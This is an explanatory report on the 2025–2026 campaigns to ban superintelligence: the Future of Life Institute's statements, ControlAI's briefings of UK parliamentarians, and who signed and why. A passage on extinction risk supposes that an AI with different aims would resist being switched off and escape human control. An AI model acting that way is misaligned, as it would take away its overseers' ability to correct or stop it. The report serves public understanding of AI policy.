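# Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence: the 2025 public statement, the lobbying of legislators, and what became of the pledges

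## What the campaigns want to prohibit, and where they started

The campaigns to prohibit superintelligence aim to get governments to outlaw the development of AI that would outperform humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Most of them date from late 2024 or later. Two non-profit organisations lead them. The American Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition and invited the public to sign it. ControlAI, which began in London, briefs legislators one at a time and asks them to take a public position. In September 2026 a Labour MP, Alex Sobel, brought a bill to the House of Commons that would ban superintelligence in the UK.

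The two organisations have not always asked for the same thing. British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's original statement asked for binding regulation, meaning rules with legal force in place of companies' voluntary promises. People who signed the institute's 2025 statement asked for a prohibition, a legal bar on development that would stay until certain conditions hold. Signing one statement does not count as signing the other, but the two are easy to confuse. For example, ControlAI's home page calls for prohibiting superintelligence and, a few lines further down, counts more than 100 UK lawmakers as supporters of "our campaign". Two milder ideas also come up in the debate. A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI above some level of capability. Pacing, a term AI company executives adopted in 2026, means deliberately slowing development without forbidding its end point.

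### Superintelligence and extinction risk

Chess programs have beaten every human for decades. A superintelligence would have a similar lead over people in scientific research, programming, negotiation, military planning and whatever else people do with their minds. The campaigners describe it as a future technology, and ControlAI thinks it could arrive before 2030.

The campaigns' definitions vary, though. ControlAI describes superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", which defines it by power more than skill. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 article by ControlAI's founder, Miotti, for the radio station LBC, describes swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control". Sobel's bill uses a test based on outcomes. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the test is whether a system could cause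 serious damage to the security of the UK. If superintelligence is only a level of ability, one can still ask whether people might learn to control it. Miotti's wording rules out control by definition, so someone who expects control to be possible could accept a ban on what he describes while opposing a ban on very capable AI.

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. The scientists who connect it with superintelligence start from how companies build these systems. Engineers train a modern AI on enormous amounts of data and then test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot read off what it will aim at. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in an endorsement for ControlAI that developers "do not understand what they are building". Suppose such a system ends up with different aims from its makers.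 It would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, since it cannot reach its aims once it is off, and if it is better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, it would also have the means. Humanity could then die out as a side effect of the system's pursuit of something else. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* contrasts such systems with nuclear weapons, which do nothing until a human decides to use them, and adds that research into giving AI reliable aims, known as alignment, is falling behind the growth in capability. How likely all this is remains a matter of judgement. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, in a post that Mondaq quotes. Other researchers reject one or another step of the argument, and some doubt that present methods lead to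 superintelligence at all.

### The two organisations

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Volunteers ran it at first, with Krakovna coordinating them, according to the institute's *About us* page. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, is its president, and Aguirre is its executive director. The institute works on AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and now reports more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe.

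The Future of Life Institute is also rich. Its *Finances* page names Elon Musk as the funder of its first research grants and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as its largest donor "by far". Buterin's gift left the institute with an endowment of about $666 million in 2021. In 2024 it spent roughly $17 million, about half of it on grants to other organisations and 11% on media and outreach, while individual and new donors gave it $85,000. The endowment allows it to run an unpopular campaign for years without depending on new donors. It refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it says that donors have no influence on its positions, except for Tallinn, who sits on its board.

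ControlAI is younger and much smaller. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, came from Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Conjecture's former chief executive, Connor Leahy, now directs ControlAI's American operation. ControlAI's *About Us* page describes a British non-profit company and an American 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby and need not publish its donors' names. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, which Miotti posted as Andrea (2026), put the team at fewer than 15 people.

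ControlAI's funding is harder to trace. Ji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, found no list of funders on its website. Ji writes a newsletter hostile to the campaign and has since corrected that headline, so his conclusions need care, but he cites company filings and press reports that anyone can check. In September 2026 the Guardian and Wired both named Tallinn, who sits on the board of the other organisation, as a backer of ControlAI. Neither gave an amount, and his share of its funding is not publicly known. In the Bundestag's lobbying register (2026), ControlAI, from a Washington address, declared donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025. The only donor it named was Secure Future Research. On Ji's reading of the filings, this is ControlAI's own British company, registered as Secure Future Research Ltd and incorporated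 on 22 August 2023. If so, the entry records money moving from one arm of ControlAI to another and doesn't identify the original donors.

### Two public texts from 2023

The tactic of collecting signatures from prominent people, which neither organisation invented, dates from the spring of 2023, when two groups published texts within about ten weeks of each other.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, that would make systems safe "beyond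 a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted governments to set up dedicated AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, and introduce watermarks on AI output and legal liability for harm. Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, all signed. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, did not sign the letter. In an essay for TIME, he granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but thought the signatories were asking for too little. He was worried about AI that becomes smarter than humans, while the letter focused on AI that could compete with them. The demands of 2025 and 2026 reflect his concern more than the letter's, because they would prohibit superintelligence and leave existing models alone.

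No laboratory paused, as MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted. In an interview for the same article, Tegmark talked about shifting the Overton window, the range of opinions considered acceptable to voice in public. The letter did better by that measure. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) said the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be winning a longer contest over public opinion. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) conceded in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up, but he pointed to a burst of government activity: President Biden's executive order on AI, the first global AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, and the EU's AI Act. It is hard to credit the letter with much of that. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before anyone signed the letter, and President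 Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published the second text, a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the companies building the most advanced systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that many of these signatories had not signed the March letter. They probably signed this one because it required nothing of them, and executives could sign it and still approve larger training runs. Some newspapers suspected the executives of seeking good publicity or regulation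 that would suit them.

ControlAI opens its UK statement by citing the 2023 statement, so that a British peer with no technical background can rely on the authority of Nobel laureates and chief executives. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that in 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was the only sitting legislator anywhere to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk. Members of a volunteer group that works with ControlAI wrote the assessment, and they disclose the conflict of interest.

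In its newsletter in 2025, the Center for AI Safety described its own earlier statement as an effort to establish a consensus about risk and the March letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable. The institute meant its October 2025 statement to do both.

### Britain: a promise of binding regulation

ControlAI could start in Westminster with a promise that the governing party had already made. On 13 June 2024, three weeks before the general election, Labour published its manifesto, as Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) records. In the passage that Computer Weekly reproduced, the party undertook to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It had said a little more about what this meant: Labour would turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties and make developers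 of frontier AI release their safety data, according to Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*

Labour won in a landslide. The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative programme, followed in July 2024. Leonard reported in *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'* that the speech mentioned the most powerful AI models but no bill to regulate them.

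The government then shifted its emphasis towards growth and security. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and took up its 50 recommendations. Most were about growth: more public computing power, zones with faster planning permission for data centres, and wider use of AI in public services. A month later ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute, which the previous government had set up in 2023 to test frontier models, as the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. They told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and help with chemical and biological weapons. But the institute went on testing frontier models, and Clifford's plan had recommended expanding it. By September 2026 Andy Burnham had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, there was still no AI bill, and Mondaq did not expect another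 King's Speech before late 2027.

By its own account, ControlAI began its UK briefings in November 2024, when a bill still looked likely. A Labour MP who signed in support of binding regulation then was endorsing party policy, but one who signed a year later was in effect mildly criticising the party's own ministers.

### What a parliamentarian can do

In this report, "parliamentarian" means a member of the Commons or the Lords. ControlAI's counts also include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The easiest formal step at Westminster is a debate, in which members speak and a minister replies, but the government does not have to do anything afterwards.

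An amendment is a proposed change to a bill already before Parliament. Any MP can table one, but in the Commons the Speaker or a committee chair selects which ones members debate, and sponsors often withdraw theirs once a minister has answered.

MPs who are not ministers can also introduce their own bills, known as private members' bills. Under the ten-minute rule, a backbencher may speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new bill on most Tuesdays and Wednesdays, and one opponent may reply for as long. The House then decides, usually without a vote, whether the member may introduce it. Permission doesn't mean that MPs support the bill. Their support is first tested at second reading, when the House debates the bill's principle and votes on it. Private members' bills get a second reading only on a limited number of Fridays, when ten-minute-rule bills wait behind those whose sponsors won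 a place in the annual ballot. If time runs out before the House reaches a bill, a single MP can stop it from going forward that day by calling out "object". Bills that survive must still get through committee, further votes and the other House before the session ends, and few do without the government's help.

Most important votes come with a whip, an instruction from the party's managers on how to vote. Ministers who defy the government whip have to resign. Backbenchers who defy it risk being passed over for promotion or suspended by the party.

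### Judging commitment

These procedures give a rough ladder for judging how far a politician has gone. Each rung usually costs more than the one below it.

1. Signing a general statement, such as the extinction sentence of May 2023.
2. Signing a specific demand, which opponents and voters can later hold against the signatory.
3. Sponsoring a text, whether an amendment or a bill, and so defending its wording in public.
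4. Voting against one's own party.
5. Passing a law, which takes a majority and, in practice, nearly always the government.

ControlAI's UK statement belongs near the bottom of the second rung. lgonza rates it a "high" commitment, but uses publicly backing specific legislation as the criterion for that rating. The statement calls on the government to keep a promise and doesn't name a bill.

Signatures led to different results in the older British campaigns that lgonza compares. From 2005 onwards, Friends of the Earth collected 412 MPs' signatures for a climate law, on a type of motion where an MP gives up almost nothing by signing. The government took up the idea within 18 months, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. In October 2011, during a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, 81 Conservative MPs defied the whip to vote for one. The Conservative Environment Network built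 a caucus of more than 130 MPs over 15 years, but the 2024 election reduced it to 49.

That last case is a reason to consider how long a commitment lasts as well as how strong it is. A commitment is durable if a politician keeps it and acts on it when they have something to lose by doing so. A signature doesn't count if the signatory has left Parliament or stays silent when a vote comes. What a politician has to lose also depends on their position. An opposition MP loses nothing by voting against the government, and a peer has no seat to defend.

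## How ControlAI recruited UK parliamentarians, from December 2024

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI sets out its strategy in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. Under the plan, campaigners first write policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that would lead to it. They then explain the danger to everyone involved in democratic decisions, including legislators, ministers, civil servants, journalists and charities, and try to get each of them to take a position on the policies. ControlAI hopes that once enough countries have passed their own restrictions, they will agree a treaty. It calls the plan obvious and invites anyone to copy it.

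ControlAI wrote its policies before it launched the British campaign. They would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, create a licensing system, and require companies to show that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it. Leticia García Martínez, a ControlAI policy adviser, gave more detail in the LessWrong comments under *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025). An independent regulator would license any training run above 10^25 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model). Large cloud providers would need a second type of licence and would have to know who their customers were, and developers who extend a licensed model's abilities would need a third type. The regulator could also ban some things outright, including superintelligence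 and self-improving AI.

ControlAI's written plan is to have people take a stance on policies, but its British campaign began by asking parliamentarians to sign a statement that described a problem and included none of those policies. According to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (García Martínez, 2026), ControlAI wanted to raise awareness and build a coalition first, and it moved on to the case for a prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. Meanwhile, it had a full draft bill ready, which parliamentary lawyers had helped to write. ControlAI had presented the bill to Downing Street and was offering it to any MP willing to introduce it.

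### From cold email to signature

ControlAI thinks of recruitment as a funnel, and lgonza lists its five stages: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action.

García Martínez writes in her essay that she first looked for parliamentarians already interested in AI, which was slow and reached few people. She then contacted members with no known interest, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. She followed up relentlessly, believing that a reply depended on her email being near the top of the inbox on the right day, and says that nobody got angry. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which colleague she should see next. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and most of the rest sat in the devolved legislatures.

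A briefing took about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. García Martínez opened by showing the parliamentarian the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and letting them read the names of the signatories, because she did not think a policy adviser had the standing to claim convincingly that AI could cause extinction. She then explained why the signatories were worried. Her main point was that AI is "grown, not built", meaning trained rather than programmed. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show they are safe before the public uses them. She also brought polling that ControlAI had carried out with YouGov and recent press articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep.

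She estimates that 80–85% of her listeners were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small jobs such as drafting a speech. This had left some of them unimpressed. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Others assumed that if an AI system misbehaved, an engineer must have programmed it to. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would step in before anything dangerous happened, because that is a board's job. Some suspected the chief executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She answered by pointing to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity. Others were defeatist and asked how a state that could not get videos of suicides off the internet would manage superintelligence.

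One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to say that they could go home very aware and still not know what to do. After that, she raised practical next steps earlier in the conversation.

Labour and Conservative meetings mostly felt alike, though she had expected them to differ. A parliamentarian's technical background or experience of working on a related law mattered more than their party. She made the same request of everyone, but reminded Labour members of what "you" had promised and everyone else of what "the government" had promised.

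This account of private conversations comes from one side, and García Martínez acknowledges that the conversations are hard to interpret. Parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so she discounts compliments and looks for actions, such as offering an introduction or signing. That approach seems right, but if most of them were new to the subject, many signatories probably made up their minds based on a short meeting with advocates for one position. Several told her that they heard more often from technology firms describing the benefits, so they had at least heard from the other side's lobbyists, though not necessarily from researchers who doubt the argument about extinction.

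Far fewer parliamentarians had reached the fourth stage of the funnel than the third. By May 2026, lgonza had counted 20 public statements about extinction risk resulting from the briefings. Even if each came from a different signatory, at most about one in six signatories had done more than add their name. A smaller group took part in debates and tabled an amendment.

### What the statement commits a signatory to

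The UK text is four sentences long, and ControlAI publishes it with the supporters' names on its *Campaign Statement* page. It opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives "have stated that" reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did state this, in May 2023, so the sentence is true, and even a peer who considered extinction far-fetched could honestly sign it. ControlAI also left out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war that gave the 2023 text its sense of scale.

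The signatories then praise specialised AI, for instance in science and medicine, for its contribution to growth, innovation and public services. This is meant to reassure people that the campaign isn't against AI in general. The strongest claim in the text follows: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The signatories make this claim themselves, and they say "would" rather than the more cautious "could".

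However, the text does not define superintelligence or explain how it would compromise security. A signatory might be thinking of an AI that escapes its makers' control, a hostile state that builds one first, or criminals with extremely good hacking tools. These worries suggest different policies. Someone who fears that China will build superintelligence may want Britain's allies to build it sooner, the opposite of what ControlAI wants. A reader who commented on García Martínez's 2026 essay also found the wording unclear, because a specialised system that beats every human at its one job could count as superintelligent.

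The UK statement ends with its demand, which is that the government keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of "binding regulation" for the most powerful AI systems, so that the country can have the benefits of AI and reduce the risks. The signatories don't ask for a ban, a licence, a threshold or a deadline. A ban would be one kind of binding regulation, so ControlAI can ask for both without contradicting itself. But signing doesn't imply support for a ban, because legally required safety testing would also be binding regulation. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany goes further and calls for an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI".

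### Weak and strong readings

On the weakest reading, a signatory agrees that eminent people are worried, that superintelligence would be bad for security, and that ministers should keep their word. On the strongest, the signatory believes that AI may kill everyone and that Parliament should stop anyone from building superintelligence. ControlAI's descriptions of its supporters fall at different points between these readings. Andrea calls them lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, which is close to the text. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI describes its early supporters as "recognizing extinction risks from AI", which goes further than the text.

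The stronger reading still has some support. Staffers and MPs who saw the draft told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were thinking about how it would look. Few voters or journalists parse a statement clause by clause, and an MP who signs this one risks a headline about killer robots however its first sentence is worded. Most signatories had also heard the full argument before they signed, or had the chance to. García Martínez writes that by early 2026 a growing number of parliamentarians were speaking openly about the need for a prohibition.

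Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, signed the statement and became one of the campaign's most prominent voices. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her warning that companies are racing towards a technology they admit could be an existential threat. When Ahmed asked her what success would look like, she said she wanted the government to recognise superintelligence formally as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place", and to see serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, so that the country would no longer depend completely on American and Chinese models. She didn't ask for a ban on superintelligence in that interview, though her views are compatible with supporting one.

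A parliamentarian's name on the list is therefore good evidence that they want binding regulation and are willing to be publicly associated with the word "extinction". Showing that they support a ban requires separate evidence, such as a speech or their sponsorship of a bill.

### How quickly the names came in

In early December 2025 the number of supporters passed 100, and the campaign received its first burst of coverage as a coalition. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) reported on 9 December that the parliamentarians thought ministers were moving too cautiously. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* noted that the supporters included former defence and AI ministers, and that the government's position was that existing rules were sufficient. Both outlets correctly described the demand as one for binding rules. Miotti went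 further in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, calling on countries to "prohibit the development of superintelligence". His call appeared a few lines after the statement the 100 had signed, so a hurried reader could easily have attributed his position to them.

ControlAI's supporters have called the coalition the first of its kind in the world. lgonza looked for earlier groups of legislators like it in the US, the EU, the UK and Canada and found none, but says the search was not exhaustive.

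The published counts give a rough growth curve.

| Date | UK supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Within three months of the launch | More than 20 | ControlAI |
| Mid-May 2025 | Roughly 25 (one in three of the 70-plus briefed) | García Martínez |
| 9 December 2025 | More than 100 | TechRepublic |
| January 2026 | More than 110 | Andrea |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | Ahmed |

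Between May and December 2025 the campaign gained about 11 supporters a month. From December to the following May it gained about five a month, and there is little sign of growth in the summer of 2026, although the figure of "more than 125" may be out of date. This slowdown doesn't fit García Martínez's theory that progress speeds up once enough parliamentarians know about the issue, because they persuade one another. ControlAI may have already recruited the people who were easiest to convince, and by early 2026 its staff were also working on debates and an amendment, which may have slowed recruitment.

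The campaign's starting date is uncertain. lgonza counts from December 2024 and gets about 94 signatories a year. ControlAI gives November, and García Martínez says she and her colleagues began in September. Counting from September lowers the rate to about 75 a year, which is still fast for a team that started with no contacts in Parliament and had roughly three people briefing politicians.

### What the conversion rate leaves out

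By May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings in the UK, including at least one with the Prime Minister's office. ControlAI says that about 48.5% of the politicians it met who were not already supporters signed after the meeting, up from one in three a year earlier. This figure excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or agreed before the briefing started.

Those exclusions are fair, since they keep ControlAI from crediting its briefings with people who were already convinced. They also mean the briefings can't account for all the signatures. If each of the 160 meetings had been with a different newcomer, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 supporters. The remaining 47 or so must have become supporters some other way, and that number would be higher if some of the meetings were repeat visits.

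The rate also leaves out everyone who never replied, by far the largest group. Andrea says that ControlAI began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. There are 650 MPs, around 800 peers and 279 members of the devolved legislatures, so 125 signatures come to about 7% of the total. (lgonza gives 8.9%, without showing the calculation.) People who accept a 45-minute meeting about the dangers of AI are likely to be more open to the message than people who ignore the email, so the rate doesn't show that half of Parliament would sign if briefed. As lgonza acknowledges, some signatories might also have been persuaded without a briefing, because AI was in the news so much.

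Emails from constituents played a smaller part. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and gives them tools for writing to their representatives. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures. Most of this activity took place in the second half of 2025 or later. The 160,000 messages reported in ControlAI's impact report cover both Britain and the United States.

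Outsiders can check very little of this beyond the supporters' names, which are public, so any MP listed without having signed could complain. The number of meetings, the conversion rate, the email totals and the estimate of what the emails achieved all come from ControlAI alone. lgonza's assessment uses figures from ControlAI's report, website and staff, so it is not independent confirmation. Backbenchers don't have to disclose whom they meet, so there is no official record to compare the figures with.

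### Who signed

lgonza divides the 125 supporters into 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. In mid-May 2026 ControlAI's public list had 120 different names on it: 44 MPs, 44 peers and the same 32 devolved members. The five missing names all belong to Westminster. The web page may have been out of date, or a few supporters may have preferred not to appear on it, in which case they had not really taken a public position.

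ControlAI lists its supporters by title, not by party, but the MPs can be matched to the parties they stood for in 2024. Twenty-five of Labour's 411 MPs signed, as did five of the nine from the Scottish National Party, all four Greens, and all four from Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalists. Only three Conservatives signed, along with one of the 72 Liberal Democrats and one MP each from Northern Ireland's Alliance Party and SDLP. No Reform UK MPs signed. The support is cross-party, but in the Commons it leans clearly to the left and towards small parties with no prospect of governing the UK. Several of the Labour signatories, including John McDonnell, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Rachael Maskell, had rebelled against their leadership over other matters, so it was not unusual for them to disagree mildly with ministers about AI.

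The peers partly correct the balance. At least fifteen are Conservatives, including Viscount Camrose, minister for AI in the previous government, and Baroness Evans, its leader of the House of Lords. Lord Browne of Ladyton was a Labour defence secretary, Lord Butler of Brockwell ran the civil service under three prime ministers, and Baroness Foster was first minister of Northern Ireland. There are also two bishops. The most senior supporters in the Commons are Sir John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary, and Anneliese Dodds, who chaired the Labour Party in opposition and left the government in February 2025.

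The campaign had much more success with former ministers than with current ones. Although ControlAI's plan includes the executive, lgonza found only about one documented ministerial meeting for the group from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and none at the department responsible for AI. The AI industry and its allies had at least 530 over the same period. lgonza notes that the comparison is lopsided because companies concentrate on ministers while ControlAI concentrates on Parliament. Still, current ministers decide whether the government introduces a bill, and former ministers can only press them to do so.

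The devolved members make up a quarter of the total: 16 from Scotland, 9 from Wales and 7 from Northern Ireland. They can speak in public and put pressure on their parties, but they cannot vote on bills at Westminster. The count of 125 came two days before the elections of 7 May 2026, so all the Scottish and Welsh members had signed before every seat in their parliaments was contested.

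## The October 2025 statement: its text, its signatories and the polls

The Future of Life Institute published its 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, two and a half years after its pause letter. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in place at least until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably", and there is "strong public buy-in". Unlike ControlAI's UK statement, it commits signatories to supporting a ban.

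The statement was launched on 22 October 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's website gives two other dates. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), which appeared at 4:01 a.m. UTC on 22 October, confirms the date. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, by Hardin (2026), announces a launch "today" but is dated 27 March 2026. That date probably comes from an update to the whole site, because the institute modified another release by Hardin, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), on the same day. The institute's list of open letters gives 22 September 2025, but pollsters didn't start work on the survey released with the statement until a week after that.

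### What would end the prohibition

In a preamble, the institute defined superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, Hardin wrote "most cognitive tasks", which is a lower bar. AI systems are better at some tasks than others, and one that beat every human at science, law and programming but failed at a fair number of everyday problems would meet the press release's definition but might not meet the preamble's.

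The prohibition covers development, so a company that trained a superintelligence and never released it would still violate it. Bloomberg Government blurred this by describing a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", and Fortune (2025) called the demand a moratorium, which sounds more temporary. Ordinary AI would stay legal. The preamble opens by saying that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, and Hardin adds that the signatories want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education.

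The safety condition requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not just that they *can*. Even if researchers found a reliable way to control such a system, many of them might still doubt that a company racing its rivals would take the time to use it, and the prohibition would then stay in place. The Daily Beast misquoted the condition with "can". A follow-up declaration in March 2026 also uses "can", so the campaigners may not have given the difference much thought.

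The signatories don't say who would decide whether scientists agree, how large a majority would count as a broad consensus, or whether scientists employed by AI companies would be included. Governments set up an international panel to assess climate research, but the statement doesn't provide for a similar body. AI researchers also disagree far more than climate scientists do, including about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

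Public buy-in is even vaguer. It could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a run of good polls, and the public could be America's or the world's. In practice the institute treats polls as evidence. Hardin writes that, according to the survey the institute released the same day, superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. But opinion can change quickly, and the signatories don't say how much support counts as strong or what would happen if it fell after development began. This condition does make the statement more than a demand for safety, because even if every scientist were satisfied, the public could refuse superintelligence because it would take their jobs or leave them with nothing worthwhile to do. The preamble lists economic obsolescence and the loss of dignity and liberty alongside extinction.

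The institute also did not name a regulator, a limit on computing power, a penalty or a treaty, or say which governments should act first. ControlAI had already drafted such details for Britain, including licences for training runs above a set size. The institute said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that each of them would know that the others oppose it too. The lack of detail became critics' main objection, but it probably also helped the institute collect signatures, because people who disagree about a licensing threshold can still agree on a 30-word statement.

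### Who signed

The scientists who signed include Russell, as well as Bengio and Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computing. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches in Beijing, also signed. The Future of Life Institute says in its October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, but it doesn't give a number. Hardin counted five Nobel laureates at the launch, and the institute counted eight in the newsletter. The original five seem to be Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John C. Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn. Counting Fihn is generous, because the 2017 Peace Prize went to the anti-nuclear campaign she ran and not to her.

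The signatories who got the most attention were two from the American populist right: Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers wanted to reach Trump's Make America Great Again movement while his own White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. They had some success, as Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported the statement to its readers in neutral terms.

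Several former security officials signed. Admiral Mike Mullen chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, Susan Rice was Obama's national security adviser, and Jon Wolfsthal worked for the National Security Council. The faith leaders include two American evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. The business figures include Wozniak, who had also signed the 2023 pause letter, and Richard Branson of Virgin. Among the artists and writers are Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, Grimes, will.i.am, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Yuval Noah Harari. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed, as did Prince Harry and Meghan, who appeared in most of the headlines.

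The Center for AI Safety, which ran the 2023 extinction statement, called the 2025 signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. That seems right, as the 2023 statement had more authority within the industry but nobody like Bannon signed it.

The institute appears to have gathered the prominent names privately, since it had more than 700 when it announced the statement. After that, anyone could sign online. The institute calls a signature "verified" if its staff have been in direct contact with the signatory or the signatory has publicly declared that they signed. It puts every published name through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its vetting team. These checks are good enough to keep out most fake celebrity signatures, but they can't show how much thought an ordinary signatory gave to the two conditions.

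### Different reasons for the same signature

The institute published short comments from signatories with the press release, and the signatories disagree about what the statement means. Russell and Bengio both treat the prohibition as a stage on the way to superintelligence they might eventually accept. Russell writes that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Bengio writes that to "safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must first learn to design AI that is incapable of harming people.

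Moore would not accept it, because he considers superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous. Harari agrees that nobody needs them. Fry argues that people could, by definition, neither understand nor control superintelligence. If he is right, scientists could never honestly agree that it was safe, so the conditional prohibition would be permanent.

Other signatories have different concerns. Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that grooms children and fills the internet with slop to sell advertising. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't affect these products, which companies already sell. Robinson is worried about human rights, and Wolfsthal about unleashing something that could be as lethal as humanity and escape human control. Prince Harry says only that AI should serve humanity and that progress depends on steering wisely, which most AI executives would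 agree with.

People can sincerely sign the same statement for different reasons, and a coalition this broad needs a text that lets them. But the coalition would be harder to hold together if a legislature started to write the law. Bengio and Russell would presumably want developers to have a way to show that a system was safe, while Moore would have little reason to want one.

### Who did not sign

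No sitting head of a leading AI laboratory signed. This is the clearest difference from the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed. A prohibition would have outlawed what some of their companies were openly trying to build. Altman told an audience in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive within five years, as SpaceDaily reported.

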